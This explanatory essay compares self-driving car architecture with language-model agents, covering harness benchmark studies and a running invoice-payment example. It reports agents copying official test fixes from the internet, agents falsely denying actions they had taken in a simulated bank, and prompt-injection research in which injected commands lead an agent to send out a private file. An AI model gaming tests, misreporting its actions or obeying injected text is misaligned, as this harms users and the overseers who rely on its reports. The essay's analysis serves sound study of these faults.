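# Self-Driving Cars as a Model for AI Agents: Sensors, Processing and Actuators

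## How a self-driving car and a language-model agent are built

A self-driving car uses computers to steer, accelerate and brake in place of a human driver. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model requests a tool (such as a web search, a command line or a payment service), the software carries out the request and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model produces a final answer. Writers often explain agents by borrowing the standard description of the car, in which sensors detect the surroundings, processing determines what to do, and actuators move the vehicle. These terms are standard in general textbooks on AI, which also apply them to thermostats and shopping programs.

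### Controller and body

*Agents and Environments*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, defines an agent as anything that acts in an environment, such as a person, a dog, a lamp, a corporation or a program that buys and sells. It divides every agent into a body and a controller. The body contains sensors, which turn stimuli such as light, sound or the contents of a web page into percepts, and actuators, which turn commands into actions. The controller receives percepts from the body and sends it commands, and has no other contact with the world. A few actions, such as human reflexes or those triggered by a robot's stop button, bypass the controller.

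A sensor turns the state of the surroundings into input for the system. An actuator carries out a command and so changes the surroundings. Processing is everything in between, including interpreting the scene, predicting, planning and choosing.

An agent built this way doesn't need a physical body. *Agents Situated in Environments*, from the same textbook, distinguishes robots, which have physical sensors and actuators, from software agents, or "bots", which operate in a purely computational environment. Either kind's behavior can depend only on its prior knowledge, the stimuli it receives, its past experience, its goals and the actions available to it.

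The controller has an exact definition. At time t it has two things to work with: the percept pₜ that has just arrived, and a belief state sₜ, meaning whatever it has kept from earlier. Two functions then specify it completely:

sₜ₊₁ = remember(sₜ, pₜ)

cₜ = command(sₜ, pₜ)

The `remember` function updates the belief state, and the `command` function produces the next command. Poole and Mackworth illustrate them with a program that buys toilet paper for a household. Its percepts are the current price and the number of rolls in stock, and its command is the number of rolls to order. One possible rule is to buy four dozen when there are fewer than five dozen in the house and the price is below 90% of the average over the last 20 days, to buy one dozen when stock falls below a dozen, and otherwise to buy nothing. To calculate the average, the program must store information about past prices.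 It can keep all 20 prices, or it can keep a single running estimate and move it each day a twentieth of the way towards the new price. The running estimate is easier to maintain but gives more weight to recent prices, so the two versions will sometimes place different orders.

An agent's command can differ from the action that results. In the same example, the program may issue a command to buy 12 rolls at $2.10 and end up with none, because the connection failed, the shop had sold out or the price moved in the meantime. Physical actuators also carry out commands imperfectly. A robot commanded to travel east at one metre per second will travel roughly east at roughly that speed, and will need time to stop.

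A self-driving car is an agent in the textbook's broad sense. The industry now uses the word more narrowly, and from here on "agent" means a language model running in a loop with tools.

### One pass through the driving pipeline

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) reports that for more than two decades, most developers built self-driving systems as a modular pipeline, with separately engineered components for sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control, and a specified interface from each to the next. Many newer systems replace much of that pipeline with a single trained network. Autoware, an open-source driving system, still uses the pipeline by default, and its developers describe the layers in *Architecture 1.0*. The three-part description of sensors, processing and actuators fits the pipeline most directly.

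In a safety report on its robotaxis, Waymo (2020) divided the driver's problem into four questions: where am I, what's around me, what will happen next, and what should I do? A car approaching a pedestrian crossing shows how software answers them. The car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the crossing has no traffic lights, and a pedestrian on the pavement is walking towards the road. The speeds and distances in this example are illustrative.

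A self-driving car's lidar measures distances by timing the return of laser pulses. Cameras record colour, and radar detects movement and keeps working in rain and fog. In 2020, Waymo's sensors covered the full circle around the car out to about 300 metres. The sensors produce points, pixels and echoes, which are not yet labelled as objects such as people. Meanwhile, localization software works out where the car is. Waymo's cars did this by matching live sensor data to a detailed three-dimensional map rather than relying on GPS. The map was made in advance and included the kerbs, lane markings and crossings.

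Perception turns the raw data into a list of objects, each with a type, a position, a speed and a heading. The pedestrian becomes one entry in this list. Prediction then estimates how each object will move over the next several seconds. The type matters because, as Waymo's engineers found, pedestrians move more slowly than cyclists but can change direction more suddenly.

Planning has to settle whether the car should stop. Autoware's *Crosswalk*, the documentation of one small planning module, shows how much arithmetic goes into a decision that a human driver makes in a glance. The module draws an attention area around the crossing and picks out any object whose predicted path enters it. For each one it finds the point where that path meets the car's own, and it compares two times:

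- the time the car needs to reach the point, which Autoware's developers call time-to-collision;
- the time the pedestrian needs to reach it, which they call time-to-vehicle.

Suppose the meeting point is 30 metres ahead of the car and 4 metres ahead of the pedestrian, who walks at 1.3 metres per second. The car would arrive in 3.0 seconds and the pedestrian in about 3.1. The module plans no stop if one would arrive well before the other, by margins that can be set. With the values in the developers' illustration, the car may pass first only if it is more than 4 seconds ahead, and may carry on behind the pedestrian only if the pedestrian is more than 13 seconds ahead. The car's lead of about 0.1 seconds meets neither condition, so the module inserts a stop point into the car's path.

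The module then calculates where the car should stop. It starts from the painted stop line, or from a set distance before the crossing if there is no line, and allows for a preferred gap to the pedestrian. If the stop point is 25 metres ahead, stopping from 10 metres per second takes a steady deceleration of 2 metres per second squared (the speed squared, divided by twice the distance). If the required braking exceeds a preferred limit, the module moves the stop point closer to the crossing, but never past a minimum distance from it. An optional setting cancels the stop if even strong braking would not stop the car in time.

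The control stage converts the resulting plan into commands for the throttle, brakes and steering, and the actuators carry them out. According to the documentation for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving platform, the component that sends commands to the vehicle hardware also returns information about the chassis to the software. This feedback makes the system a closed loop, in which the measured result of each action informs the next. If the brakes slow the car less than the plan assumed, the next cycle starts from the car's actual speed.

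Autoware's *Driving through a crosswalk* shows the end of the encounter as a flowchart. The car stops once, waits a few seconds, checks whether anyone is on its planned path, and drives on if the path is clear.

### One pass through the agent's loop

An employee in a company's accounts office asks a language-model agent to pay a supplier's invoice for 1,840 euros, which the office has already approved. The supplier sent the invoice by e-mail, with an account number and a payment reference. The agent has one tool that reads the mailbox and another that submits orders to a payment service.

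The language model only takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot open a mailbox itself. The software around it, called the harness, does everything else. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), Michael Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, details the harness for Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt, which for the invoice would contain standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the employee's request. It then sends the prompt to the model, which generates a response in a step known as inference. The response is either a final message to the user or a request to call a tool.

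Here the response is a request to call the mailbox tool and fetch the supplier's message. Anthropic's developer guide, *How tool use works*, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model outputs a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. For most tools, the developer's own code then runs the operation and sends back the result, although Anthropic runs some, such as web search, on its own servers. The model receives a description of the tool beforehand and the result afterwards, but has no access to the tool's code.

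The harness runs the mailbox tool and appends the text of the e-mail to the prompt. Then it calls the model again with the instructions, the request, the first tool call and the e-mail. The model outputs a request to call the payment service, with the supplier's name, account number, amount and reference filled in from the e-mail. The harness submits the order. The payment service replies that it has accepted the order for processing, and the harness appends that reply to the prompt. On the third call, the model produces a sentence telling the employee that it has submitted the payment. The sentence contains no tool request, so the loop ends. This short task takes three rounds of inference and two tool calls, but Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before it returns to the user.

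A language-model agent has both of the textbook's functions. Inference is the `command` function, and the `remember` function mostly appends text to the prompt, which serves as the belief state and is kept in the harness. Codex sends the whole accumulated conversation with every request, so the model depends on the harness for its record of the task. The conversation can't grow forever, because every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. When the conversation in Codex passes a threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. The same choice between a full record and a shorter one arises on a smaller scale in the toilet-paper program, which can store 20 prices or keep one running estimate.

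The agent also has a gap between command and action. "Accepted for processing" does not mean that the supplier has the money. The bank may reject the order an hour later, for example because the supplier has closed the account. The agent will find out only if it has a tool for checking payment status and the model calls it. Otherwise, the last entry in its record will still show the payment as accepted.

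### The usual mapping

Laid side by side, the two machines suggest an obvious correspondence.

| Part | Self-driving car | Language-model agent | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Cameras, lidar, radar, wheel-speed readings | The user's request and the results that tools return | The text of the e-mail; the payment service's reply |
| Processing | Perception, prediction, planning and control software | The language model | Finding the amount and account; choosing to pay |
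| Actuator | Steering, throttle, brakes | Tools | The call to the payment service |

Versions of this table appear in developer tutorials and research papers. In *Get to know AI agents*, written for IBM's developer site, Pandit describes an agent as a language model in a wrapper, with an environment, sensors, actuators and a decision-making "brain". The actuators are the tools, and the sensors are cameras or microphones. This description follows the robot closely, even though an agent that pays invoices has no camera or microphone. *The Shadow Self* (2026), a paper on agents whose values go wrong, similarly describes traditional agents as having a sensing mechanism, decision logic and the ability to act, and puts the language model in the position of the decision logic. It stresses that conventional agents follow fixed policies, while the model uses general knowledge and reasoning in language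 to plan.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) describes an agent as usually having five modules: perception, memory, tools, reasoning and action. In its self-driving example, the system finds that a barrier is closer than expected and changes its plan to slow down or detour. The survey calls the whole process a closed loop of "perception-decision-action-feedback". It lists tools separately from action, whereas Pandit treats them as the same thing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, calls tools the primary bridge between a model's reasoning and its actions in the world, which makes them sound like actuators. But it also counts retrieval as a kind of tool, and retrieval fetches information to add to the model's knowledge, which is what a sensor does. In the invoice task, the mailbox tool belongs in the top row of the table as a sensor, and the payment tool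 belongs in the bottom row as an actuator. The harness, which has no row in the table, handles both tools in exactly the same way.

Jesse Hu, who has worked on both kinds of system, makes the most developed case for the comparison. According to AI Engineer's conference profile, *Jesse Hu*, he built machine-learning systems at Google and YouTube, then worked on data, reward modeling and evaluation at the robotaxi company Waymo, and in 2024 co-founded Abundant, which makes training environments and tests for agents. In *Agents are Robots Too*, a 2025 talk to programmers, Hu argued that a digital agent has a body just as a robot does. In his account, the agent acts through programming interfaces and tools, and the surroundings it works in are terminals, browsers and virtual machines. The talk draws on general robotics practice and contains no details of Waymo's internal systems.

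Hu's thesis is more about engineering effort than about which parts correspond. Hu mainly compares a robot and an agent as complete systems that sense and change their surroundings, and only secondarily compares a language model to a robot's brain. Hu uses an illustrative split, not a measured one, of 1% model and 99% everything else to argue that even a strong model leaves most of the work undone, including integration, simulation, monitoring and retraining on failures. Several robotics practices would then carry over to agents. A controller that turns the steering wheel has to measure how far the car actually turned, and similarly, an agent that starts a long-running command needs a way to watch the output and stop the process early. A robot's designers also choose how often it observes the world, such as 50 times a second in Hu's example. Agents' timing still comes mostly from conversation.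 They call a tool and wait for the complete result, and they don't notice anything that happens in the meantime until the wait is over.

*DrivingBench* (2026) connected general-purpose agent applications, including Codex and Claude Code, to a real Toyota Corolla. The applications ran on a laptop and used the car as a tool through a server built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Researchers had long doubted that this could work because they thought language models responded too slowly for the physical world and had a poor grasp of space and of cause and effect. According to the essay *Robot-Use Agents*, the newest models are beginning to overcome those limits. Even if a language model can operate a car, though, it doesn't follow that a car is a good model of an agent.

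### Three tests of the comparison

Any system with inputs and outputs, even a vending machine, fits a three-part diagram, so being able to fill in the table proves little. The comparison is useful if it helps someone build an agent, find its faults or make it safer. Three questions test whether it does.

The sensors, processing and actuators are easy to find in a self-driving car. A mechanic can unbolt the lidar, for example. The same three labels fit a language-model agent if they pick out components that do different jobs and leave out nothing important. The obvious components to check are the mailbox tool, the payment tool, the harness and the growing record that the harness keeps.

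Faults are easier to trace when a system's parts meet at an interface that an engineer can inspect. In a self-driving car, perception passes planning a list of objects that the engineer can read. If the car brakes hard at an empty crossing and the list contains a pedestrian who was never there, the fault lies in perception. If the list is right, the fault lies in a later stage. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* describes an intermediate design that keeps this boundary even when neural networks handle both perception and planning, because it makes debugging and testing easier. Now suppose a language-model agent pays 18,400 euros instead of 1,840. The harness has copies of the e-mail and the payment request. The engineer needs to know whether the model misread the amount or read it correctly and then did something else with it, and whether any record from between those two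 steps shows which happened.

**Do known faults and safeguards carry over?** The comparison is appealing in practice because carmakers have spent years learning how these systems fail. Autoware's crossing module has to cope with perception software that mistakes a tree or a pole for a pedestrian. It also has to cope with people who stand at the kerb with no intention of crossing, so it stops yielding after a set time to keep the car from waiting indefinitely. Waymo's 2020 cars carried backup steering and braking and a second computer that could bring the vehicle to a safe stop if the main one failed. An agent in the accounts office could plausibly misread a digit much as a car misreads a pole, and a time limit could also keep it from waiting indefinitely. But a safeguard carries over properly only if it works in the agent for the same reason that it works in the car. Stopping a car is a safeguard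 because a stationary car, in most places, no longer adds to the danger. It is less clear what the equivalent would be for an agent that halts after sending a payment order and before reading the reply. Anyone using the comparison also has to ask whether agents have faults that no car has, since an engineer trained on cars would not think to look for them.

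## How much depends on the software around the model

A car's behaviour depends on the whole vehicle, and Jesse Hu applies the same idea to agents with an illustrative split of 1% model and 99% everything else. The split describes engineering effort, which is a poor guide to how much each part affects behaviour. Brake pads, for example, account for very little of the engineering in a car, but the car can't stop properly without them. So even if the split is right about engineers' time, it doesn't show how much an agent's behaviour would change if someone replaced the model or the software around it.

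Engineers can measure how much depends on the harness by keeping the same model and swapping the harness. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, give the harness six jobs. In the invoice task, the harness determines how the e-mail's text reaches the model, how much of the earlier record stays in the prompt, when the loop stops, how a payment request turns into an order, where intermediate results go, and whether anything checks the order first. Swapping harnesses tests only part of the lesson, because it leaves out the rest of Hu's 99%, such as simulation, monitoring and retraining.

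### An invented example of a factorial experiment

A factorial experiment runs every model in every harness, preferably several times. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, split each score into five terms:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + rerun deviation

Suppose two models, A and B, each process the same 100 invoices in two harnesses, X and Y, and each combination of model and harness runs twice. The counts of correctly paid invoices in this table are invented.

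| Invented data | Harness X | Harness Y | Average for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73, 75 | 73, 75 | 74 |
| Model B | 61, 63 | 69, 71 | 66 |
| Average for the harness | 68 | 72 | 70 |

Model A averages 4 invoices above the overall average of 70 and model B averages 4 below it, so the model effect is plus or minus 4. The harness effect is plus or minus 2, with harness Y above the average and harness X below it. If the two effects added up, model A in harness X would average 70 + 4 − 2 = 72. It averages 74, and the extra 2 is the interaction, which arises because harness Y raises model B's average by 8 invoices and leaves model A's unchanged. Each run also differs by 1 from the average for its model and harness, and this difference is the rerun deviation.

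We can compare the terms by squaring each one and adding up the squares over the eight runs. The model contributes 8 × 4² = 128, the harness 8 × 2² = 32, the interaction another 32, and the reruns 8 × 1² = 8. The total is 200, so the model accounts for 64% of the variation, the harness and the interaction for 16% each, and the reruns for 4%. Wang and colleagues add the harness and the interaction and call the sum the harness share, which is 32% here.

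These percentages apply only to the models and harnesses in the table, not to agents in general. For example, replacing model B with a second copy of model A would reduce both the model's share and the harness share to zero. If each pairing ran only once, nobody could tell an interaction from random variation.

Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The harness share was about a quarter. One model, Gemma4-26B, succeeded at finding facts in long patient histories 49% of the time in the ZeroClaw harness and 77% of the time in Codex. Harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent answered at all than in how well it did on the questions it answered in every harness.

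### Large differences between harnesses

In May 2026, Zhang, Xu and colleagues made the boldest claim for the harness's importance in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults that the agent has to fix, with automatic tests to check each fix. They ran each pairing of model and harness twice. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. On average, the variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the variance across models. Each model scored highest in one of the three harnesses.

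Zhang and colleagues explain the result with control theory. They treat the harness as the controller of a closed loop and the model as a policy that the harness governs, whereas the model is usually treated as the controller.

Two of their choices pushed the ratio up. They picked models with almost the same score on a public coding leaderboard, and they deliberately made the weakest harness bare, with no retries after a failed tool call, no trimming of the record and no checking of output. The other two harnesses differ by 9, 5 and 1.5 points for the three models, which is much closer to the differences between models. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the ratio of 7.8 holds elsewhere, and they limit their thesis to long tasks and models of similar strength. They ask only that anyone who publishes an agent's score disclose the harness that produced it.

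Finished products can differ by just as much. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in the OpenHands harness and 19 in the PI harness. GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. A buyer would therefore rank Claude first by 8 percentage points after testing in OpenHands, but GPT first by 30 after testing in PI.

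Judging from the logs, one reason may be that PI's command line has no default time limit, so a command that never returns can leave the agent waiting until the whole task runs out of time. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on more than half of its commands there. Kimi K3 set none in an image-editing task. It started a graphics program that waited indefinitely for input, and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no output. In a harness called openJiuwen, Kimi K3 made the same mistake, but the harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported the timeout. The model then found the missing instruction, checked the image and passed. Jesse Hu warned about agents that can't watch or stop a long-running command, and in this case the harness alone determined whether that fault made the task fail.

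*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) found a similar contrast on 67 office tasks in several languages. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1 stayed within one point across all four harnesses. Each figure is the best of up to three runs, so a single run may score lower.

### Harness swaps compared with reruns

*Finding the Right Fit* counted only one run of each task, so it can't show how much scores vary between identical runs. Liu and Han (2026) designed their study, *What Does a Harness Buy?*, around measuring that variation. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line, and then repeated many of the same pairings of model and software unchanged.

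On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, rerunning the same model with the same harness (the software around it) typically flipped 13% of the outcomes between pass and fail. Swapping the harness also flipped 13%, while swapping the model flipped 26%. No harness led consistently across the seven models. On about 445 other tasks, which four of the models attempted, Liu and Han could rule out a gap of more than 5 points between harnesses in eight of twelve comparisons.

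The harness did make a difference in particular pairings, and the direction depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. A likely cause is that when a response hit the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode did not. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended at the limit, 33 failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, while the gap between the two was under 2 points on the larger set.

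Cost varied more across harnesses than success did. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks passed. With Claude Opus 5.5, the cost difference was under 10%. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, against about 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But the lighter harness isn't always cheaper. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent needed 141 steps to Claude Code's 104 and used the most tokens.

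Rerun variation also limits what a small test can show. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, a true difference of 13 points would reach statistical significance only about half the time. With 445 tasks, a test would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. The 17 tasks that Claude Opus 5 lost between OpenHands and PI seem too many to be due to chance. If reruns there also flipped 13% of outcomes, about 8 of the 63 tasks would change, and some of those changes would cancel out. Gaps of two or three points from single runs are much less reliable.

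In some settings reruns vary far more. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images, and ran 432 configurations of each task five times. In 42% of the configurations, the agent finished in some runs and not in others. They conclude that a fair comparison takes about five runs. They also varied what the agent knew at the start, from the bare task to a full recipe for using the right specialist program. That information had a larger effect than the time limit or the size of the model, though the largest model had about eleven times as many parameters as the smallest. Giving the agent a dedicated checking tool changed how it checked its work, but a request in the prompt hardly did.

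### Stronger models and harder tasks

If harnesses mainly make up for weak models, their effect should shrink as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), a study of software agents, tested this with five Qwen and five DeepSeek models of increasing strength. Each model ran in both mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode.

On repairs to existing software, OpenCode's lead with Qwen shrank from 6 percentage points (18 of 300 tasks) with the weakest model to 2.67 points (8 tasks) with the strongest. The DeepSeek results were less consistent. OpenCode helped the oldest model very little and the middle ones more, and with the strongest the two harnesses scored 34.3% and 33.7%, a difference of two tasks.

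The pattern reversed when the task was to write a whole program from scratch, and only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent, 51.7 in OpenCode and 52.3 in Claude Code. A plausible reading is that a weak model can't make use of an elaborate harness on an open-ended task, and that a strong model doesn't need one for a small repair.

On the same program-writing tasks, adding components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time didn't always help. File-handling tools raised the strongest Qwen model's score by 4.6 points, and helper agents built for that kind of task raised it by 5.9. Compressing the record cut the input by more than half but lowered the score by 4.9 points, probably because it dropped requirements that the agent needed later.

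### Compliance with a bank's rules

An agent can complete a task and still break a rule while doing it. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, built a simulated retail bank whose manual paraphrases European rules on credit, payments, data protection and money laundering. Four open-weight models each handled 156 customer cases in each of five harnesses, for a total of 3,120 conversations. A case counted as correct if the agent did everything required and nothing forbidden. The scoring used the actions the agent carried out and the messages it sent.

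Averaged across the models, scores differed little between harnesses, ranging from 87.3% to 92.1% correct. But the scores of one model, Qwen3.8-flash-next, varied by 11.5 points. It was the most compliant of the four models when a reviewer checked its actions, and the least compliant when it had to search for the bank's policy instead of having the manual in its prompt. For another model, the harness made no detectable difference. A test of whether harness effects differ between models gave a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evidence that they do is only suggestive.

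The reviewer, a second call to the same model, could block an action or a message before it went out. It cut violations from 9.6% of cases to 6.4% without making the agent refuse more permitted requests, which supports the case for making the system safe rather than relying on the model alone. But it didn't help with the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a credit agreement. Agents got two thirds of those cases right with or without it, presumably because the reviewer made the same mistake in counting days.

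In about 26% of violations, the agent told the customer that it had not done what it had just done. Typically it cancelled a loan after the deadline, then wrote that it could not cancel because the deadline had passed. A test that checks only the conversation could easily miss this. These false denials were most common, at 41% of violations, in the harness that collects the action list and the customer message in a single reply. In several of those replies, the model corrected its date calculation partway through the message, after it had already listed the cancellation. Huyut treats the size of the effect as approximate because language models did the labelling and the customer's scripted second message presupposed a refusal.

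### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which models and harnesses the researchers chose to compare. Zhang and colleagues used models of nearly equal ability and included a deliberately bare harness, so scores could vary little between models but widely between harnesses. By contrast, in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), an analysis across many benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. But its formula has no interaction term, so a harness that raises one model's score and lowers another's can appear average. Huyut's figures show how large the hidden differences can be, with a spread between harnesses of 4.8 points across all the models together and 11.5 for one of them.

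The harness's effect also depends on the task and the model. A small repair gives a harness few chances to go wrong, but in a long command-line session a single hung command can end the run. A strong model can also leave a harness little to improve. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 93% to 95% of Liu and Han's larger set in every harness. The strongest DeepSeek model also did equally well in two harnesses, but at about 34%, which left plenty of room to improve. *Beyond the Model* suggests that the tasks' similarity to the model's training may be part of the reason.

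The title of Liu and Han's paper includes the phrase "Tokens, Mostly". The evidence supports that claim for mature coding products with the network switched off, but it doesn't apply to harnesses that don't give the model the policy manual or that let a command hang.

### Evaluating a model apart from its system

The experiments support the lesson from driving, though in a weaker form than the 99% figure implies. The model still matters a great deal. In Liu and Han's test, replacing the model flipped twice as many outcomes as replacing the harness, and no harness in the simulated bank repaired the date arithmetic. A model's score in one named harness is therefore useful when the candidates are far apart. When they are close, the harness may determine the ranking, and a company choosing between them needs to test the pairings of model and harness it might use, several times each and on its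 own kind of task.

Liu and Han found a behaviour that depended on both the model and the software around it. Some of their early runs gave agents access to the internet, where the official repairs for the test tasks are public. Agents with DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official repair in 312 of 439 attempts, while agents with Claude models did so in 4 of 445. The harness and its permissions made the shortcut possible, but how often an agent took it depended heavily on the model. Researchers would have missed this behaviour if they had tested the models offline, and would have mistaken it for skill if they had tested them online but recorded only passes.

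Such a test also goes out of date. Liu and Han cite research by Ben Sghaier and colleagues, which found that popular harnesses ship more than two releases a day. It also found that, with a fixed model, 35 consecutive releases of one harness brought no significant gain and nearly doubled token use. The accounts office could reasonably keep the version it has tested until it has time to test another.

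## What an agent reads, compared with what a car senses

An agent's behaviour depends on what it can read, much as a car's driving depends on what its sensors detect. When Liu and Han gave agents internet access, many copied official repairs that they couldn't have found offline. But the two kinds of input arrive on different schedules, and engineers have to check them differently. The largest difference is that people write much of what an agent reads, and some write it to change what the agent does.

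### When each system looks

A car's sensors keep running whether or not the planning software needs their data. If they report ten times a second, a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers one metre between reports, and a pedestrian walking at 1.3 metres per second covers 13 centimetres. An observation a tenth of a second old is only slightly wrong, and prediction software can correct most of the error by assuming that the pedestrian kept walking. Engineers can choose a sampling rate by working out how far things move between samples.

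An agent usually reads only when the model calls a tool, and the facts it relies on can change all at once. Suppose the invoice agent confirms at 9:00 that the office has approved the payment, works on other invoices for twenty minutes and submits the order at 9:20. If a manager withdrew the approval at 9:10, the agent pays an invoice it should not have paid. Extrapolation would not have helped, because nothing at 9:00 indicated that the approval would change. The important measure for the agent is therefore the age of a fact when the agent acts on it.

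Reading more often would help, but it uses many tokens if the model does the reading. A 100-token status message, checked every second for an hour, would add 360,000 tokens to the prompt, nearly all of them repeating that nothing had changed. Ordinary code in the harness can check instead and call the model only when the status changes. For the approval, it would be even better if the payment service confirmed it at the moment it accepts the order, so that the approval can't change between the check and the order.

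The agent also selects which data it receives. Waymo's 2020 sensors covered 360 degrees around the car, so a cyclist approaching from behind appeared in the data even if no software was searching for one. A mailbox tool returns only the messages that match the model's query. If the supplier sent a second e-mail withdrawing the invoice, but the query matched only the message with the invoice in it, the prompt would contain no sign of the second e-mail. A developer can make the tool return all recent messages from the supplier instead, but that uses more tokens and gives outsiders more chances to put text in the prompt.

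### A second source for the same fact

Cameras, lidar and radar measure the same pedestrian by different physical means. The benefit of combining them depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Suppose the camera misses one pedestrian in 100, and so does the radar. Both will miss the same pedestrian one time in 10,000 if their misses are unrelated, but one time in 100 if every miss has a shared cause, such as a parked van that blocks both sensors.

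In the invoice task, the account number comes from a single e-mail. Having another model read the e-mail could catch a misread digit but not a false number, because both models read the same source. Calling the telephone number at the bottom of the e-mail wouldn't reliably expose a false account number either, since a fraudster who changed one could have changed both. The office's supplier register is an independent source if somebody compiled it before the e-mail arrived and from other information.

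Two sources can disagree without showing which is right. Suppose one of 1,000 invoices has a fraudulent account number and ten others come from suppliers who have changed banks since the office last updated its register. Comparing the invoices with the register flags all 11, and someone has to work out which are genuine. A car with conflicting sensor readings can slow down while new measurements come in, but an agent that holds a payment may get no more evidence until someone finds it.

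### Instructions and data in one sequence

A false account number is ordinary fraud and could fool a human clerk as easily as an agent. But the e-mail could also contain a sentence addressed to the agent, such as an order to forward the office's correspondence to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. A clerk would find such a sentence bizarre, but an agent may carry it out and then pay the invoice as usual.

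In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report that accompanies the model), Anthropic notes that an attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. The same e-mail sent to a thousand inboxes can affect every agent that summarises it. The danger is greatest for agents that can both read private data and act for the user, as the invoice agent can.

The attack is possible because instructions and data reach the model as one sequence of tokens. The harness puts one marker before the employee's request and another before the e-mail, and developers train models to follow the user's text and to treat a tool's results as information. But the markers are also tokens in the sequence, and they affect how the model treats the text only because of that training. By contrast, a payment program's code treats whatever is in the account number field as an account number, so a sentence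 typed there produces an error message.

### Style and source

A model might ignore an injected command because it correctly represents the e-mail as outside material, in which case the command's wording would make no difference. Or it might have learned from training examples that requests to upload password files are usually attacks, which helps only against attacks that resemble the examples. The output is the same in both cases, so an ordinary test can't distinguish them.

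Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside the models to find out. They took neutral passages of web text and wrapped each passage in the markers for five roles: system instructions, user, the model's own reasoning, the model's answer and tool result. They recorded the model's internal activations hₜ at each token t, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the marker from the activations alone. Since the passages were the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. It could then give any token a probability for each role. For the user role, they call this probability "Userness":

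Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

Ye and colleagues next took messages from real users and labelled them as tool results. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% in four open-weight models, though it should have fallen to about zero if the models went by the labels. Text in the style of a model's reasoning gave a similar result in a case study of one conversation. The text scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers and 85% with markers that labelled everything as the user's. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion. The models internally represent text that sounds like a particular source in almost the same way as text that comes from it.

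To test whether the confusion leads to harmful actions, the researchers had an agent summarise web pages that contained a command to send out a private file. They kept the command the same and varied the text around it in 212 ways. Over 1,000 trials, the agent sent the file 2% of the time when the command's Userness was in the lowest range and 70% of the time when it was in the highest range. They could measure Userness before the model began its response.

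These trials alone don't prove that confusion is the cause, because the surrounding text might have made the agent more obedient in some other way. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Ye and colleagues added passages that imitated a model's reasoning to harmful requests in a chat, and the requests succeeded 61% of the time. When another model rewrote the passages in a different style but kept their argument, the success rate fell to 10%. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. The rewriting may have changed more than the passages' apparent source, but a model that relied on the labels probably would not have been so sensitive to style.

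The model also represented passages less strongly as system text the later they came in a long set of system instructions, and inserting more system markers did not help. If the accounts office puts its most important payment rule at the end of a long manual, the rule may therefore influence the model less than the office expects.

Ye and colleagues measured internal representations only in models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the commercial models they attacked date from 2025. Newer models may keep better track of where text comes from. If they merely recognise more attacks, however, they will also distrust some legitimate requests. For example, an agent that has learned to distrust any request to pay a new account will hesitate when the employee makes that request, because it differs from an attacker's only in its source.

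### Road signs and police signals

A car's input, like an agent's, contains instructions as well as data. People put up stop signs to instruct drivers, and a police officer's raised hand can override a green light.

In a traditional driving pipeline, a classifier assigns each sign to one of a short, fixed list of types, such as "stop" or "speed limit 50", and the planning software applies the rule that engineers attached to that type. Engineers can treat an officer's gestures the same way, with a few categories such as stop, go and turn. A fake stop sign may still stop the car, and *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier attacks that used patterns on the road to mislead lane detection or fed false points to a lidar. But the fixed list limits what a forged sign can achieve. No type of sign means "leave your route and drive to this address", so the planning software has no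 rule for a board with those words on it.

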